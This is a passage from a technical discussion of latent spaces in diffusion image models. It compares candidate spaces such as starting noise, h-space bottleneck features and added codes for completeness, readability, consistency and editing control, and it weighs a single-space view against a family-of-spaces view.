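Karczewski and colleagues include the denoising step in the latent space, so they don't have to choose one. A point in their "spacetime" is a pair $(x_t, t)$, which represents the distribution of clean images that a random sampler might produce from $x_t$. At $t = 0$ that distribution contains a single image. At $t = T$ it is nearly the same for every $x_T$, so starting noises are almost impossible to tell apart.

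The distance between two points is how much these probabilities change along the shortest path between them. A path between two photographs adds noise until it has removed what is specific to the first, then removes noise to bring in what is specific to the second. The less similar the photographs are, the noisier the middle of the path is. On 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs, this distance had almost no correlation with LPIPS (about −7%) but correlated 53% with an older index of structural similarity. It therefore measures something other than how different two pictures look to people, and it does not provide directions for attributes such as age.

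### One semantic space or a family of spaces

| Candidate | Complete | Readable | Constant | Gives control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_T$, deterministic sampler | Yes | Barely | Little evidence | Unreliable |
| $x_T$, random sampler | No | No | No | Very little |
| $x_t$ at a middle step, deterministic sampler | Yes | Yes, with directions computed for each image | Not between images | Yes, for properties still open |
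| $x_T$ and the usual added noise | Yes | No | No | Poor |
| $x_T$ and edit-friendly noise | Yes | Position and colour | Across images | Yes, for position and colour |
| Bottleneck maps from all steps | No | Yes, best for faces | Largely, for faces | Yes, mainly for the main object |
| Added code alone | Nearly | Yes | Yes, for faces | Yes |
| Added code and matching $x_T$ | Yes | Yes, in the code | Yes, for faces | Yes |

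Kwon and colleagues hold that diffusion models already have a semantic latent space, and the case for this rests on readability and control. Their shifts work on a frozen model that nobody trained for editing, and the same shift adds a smile to many faces. Completeness may also be too strict a test. The 512-number code of StyleGAN2, a GAN widely used for editing, rebuilds photographs of real faces with an LPIPS difference of 0.168, which is worse than every entry in the reconstruction table above, yet people still call it a latent space. But a GAN's code determines every picture that the GAN itself generates, whereas bottleneck features don't determine the pictures a diffusion model generates.

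On the other view, a diffusion model has a family of spaces, one for each step. Saito and Matsubara write that diffusion models lack an explicit low-dimensional latent space, and that skip connections prevent the bottleneck features from being a self-contained description. Karczewski and colleagues include the step in the definition of their space. This view explains why the same edit has different effects at different steps, why bottleneck maps emphasise haze at one step and content at another, and why directions computed for one image at a middle step transfer poorly to other images.

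The spaces in the family are closely related, however. Under DDIM, each noisy image in a run determines all the others, so every step contains the same information, arranged differently. For Gaussian data, going from one step to another only rescales each component, so the spaces could reasonably be called a single space seen at different scales. The differences matter more when a run could lead to distinct alternatives, such as a dog or a car.

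The view that one variable is the model's latent space is therefore most convincing for a U-Net trained on aligned faces, with edits confined to the first half of the denoising run. It is less convincing for varied data such as ImageNet, and h-space cannot be that variable in most diffusion transformers because they have no bottleneck.
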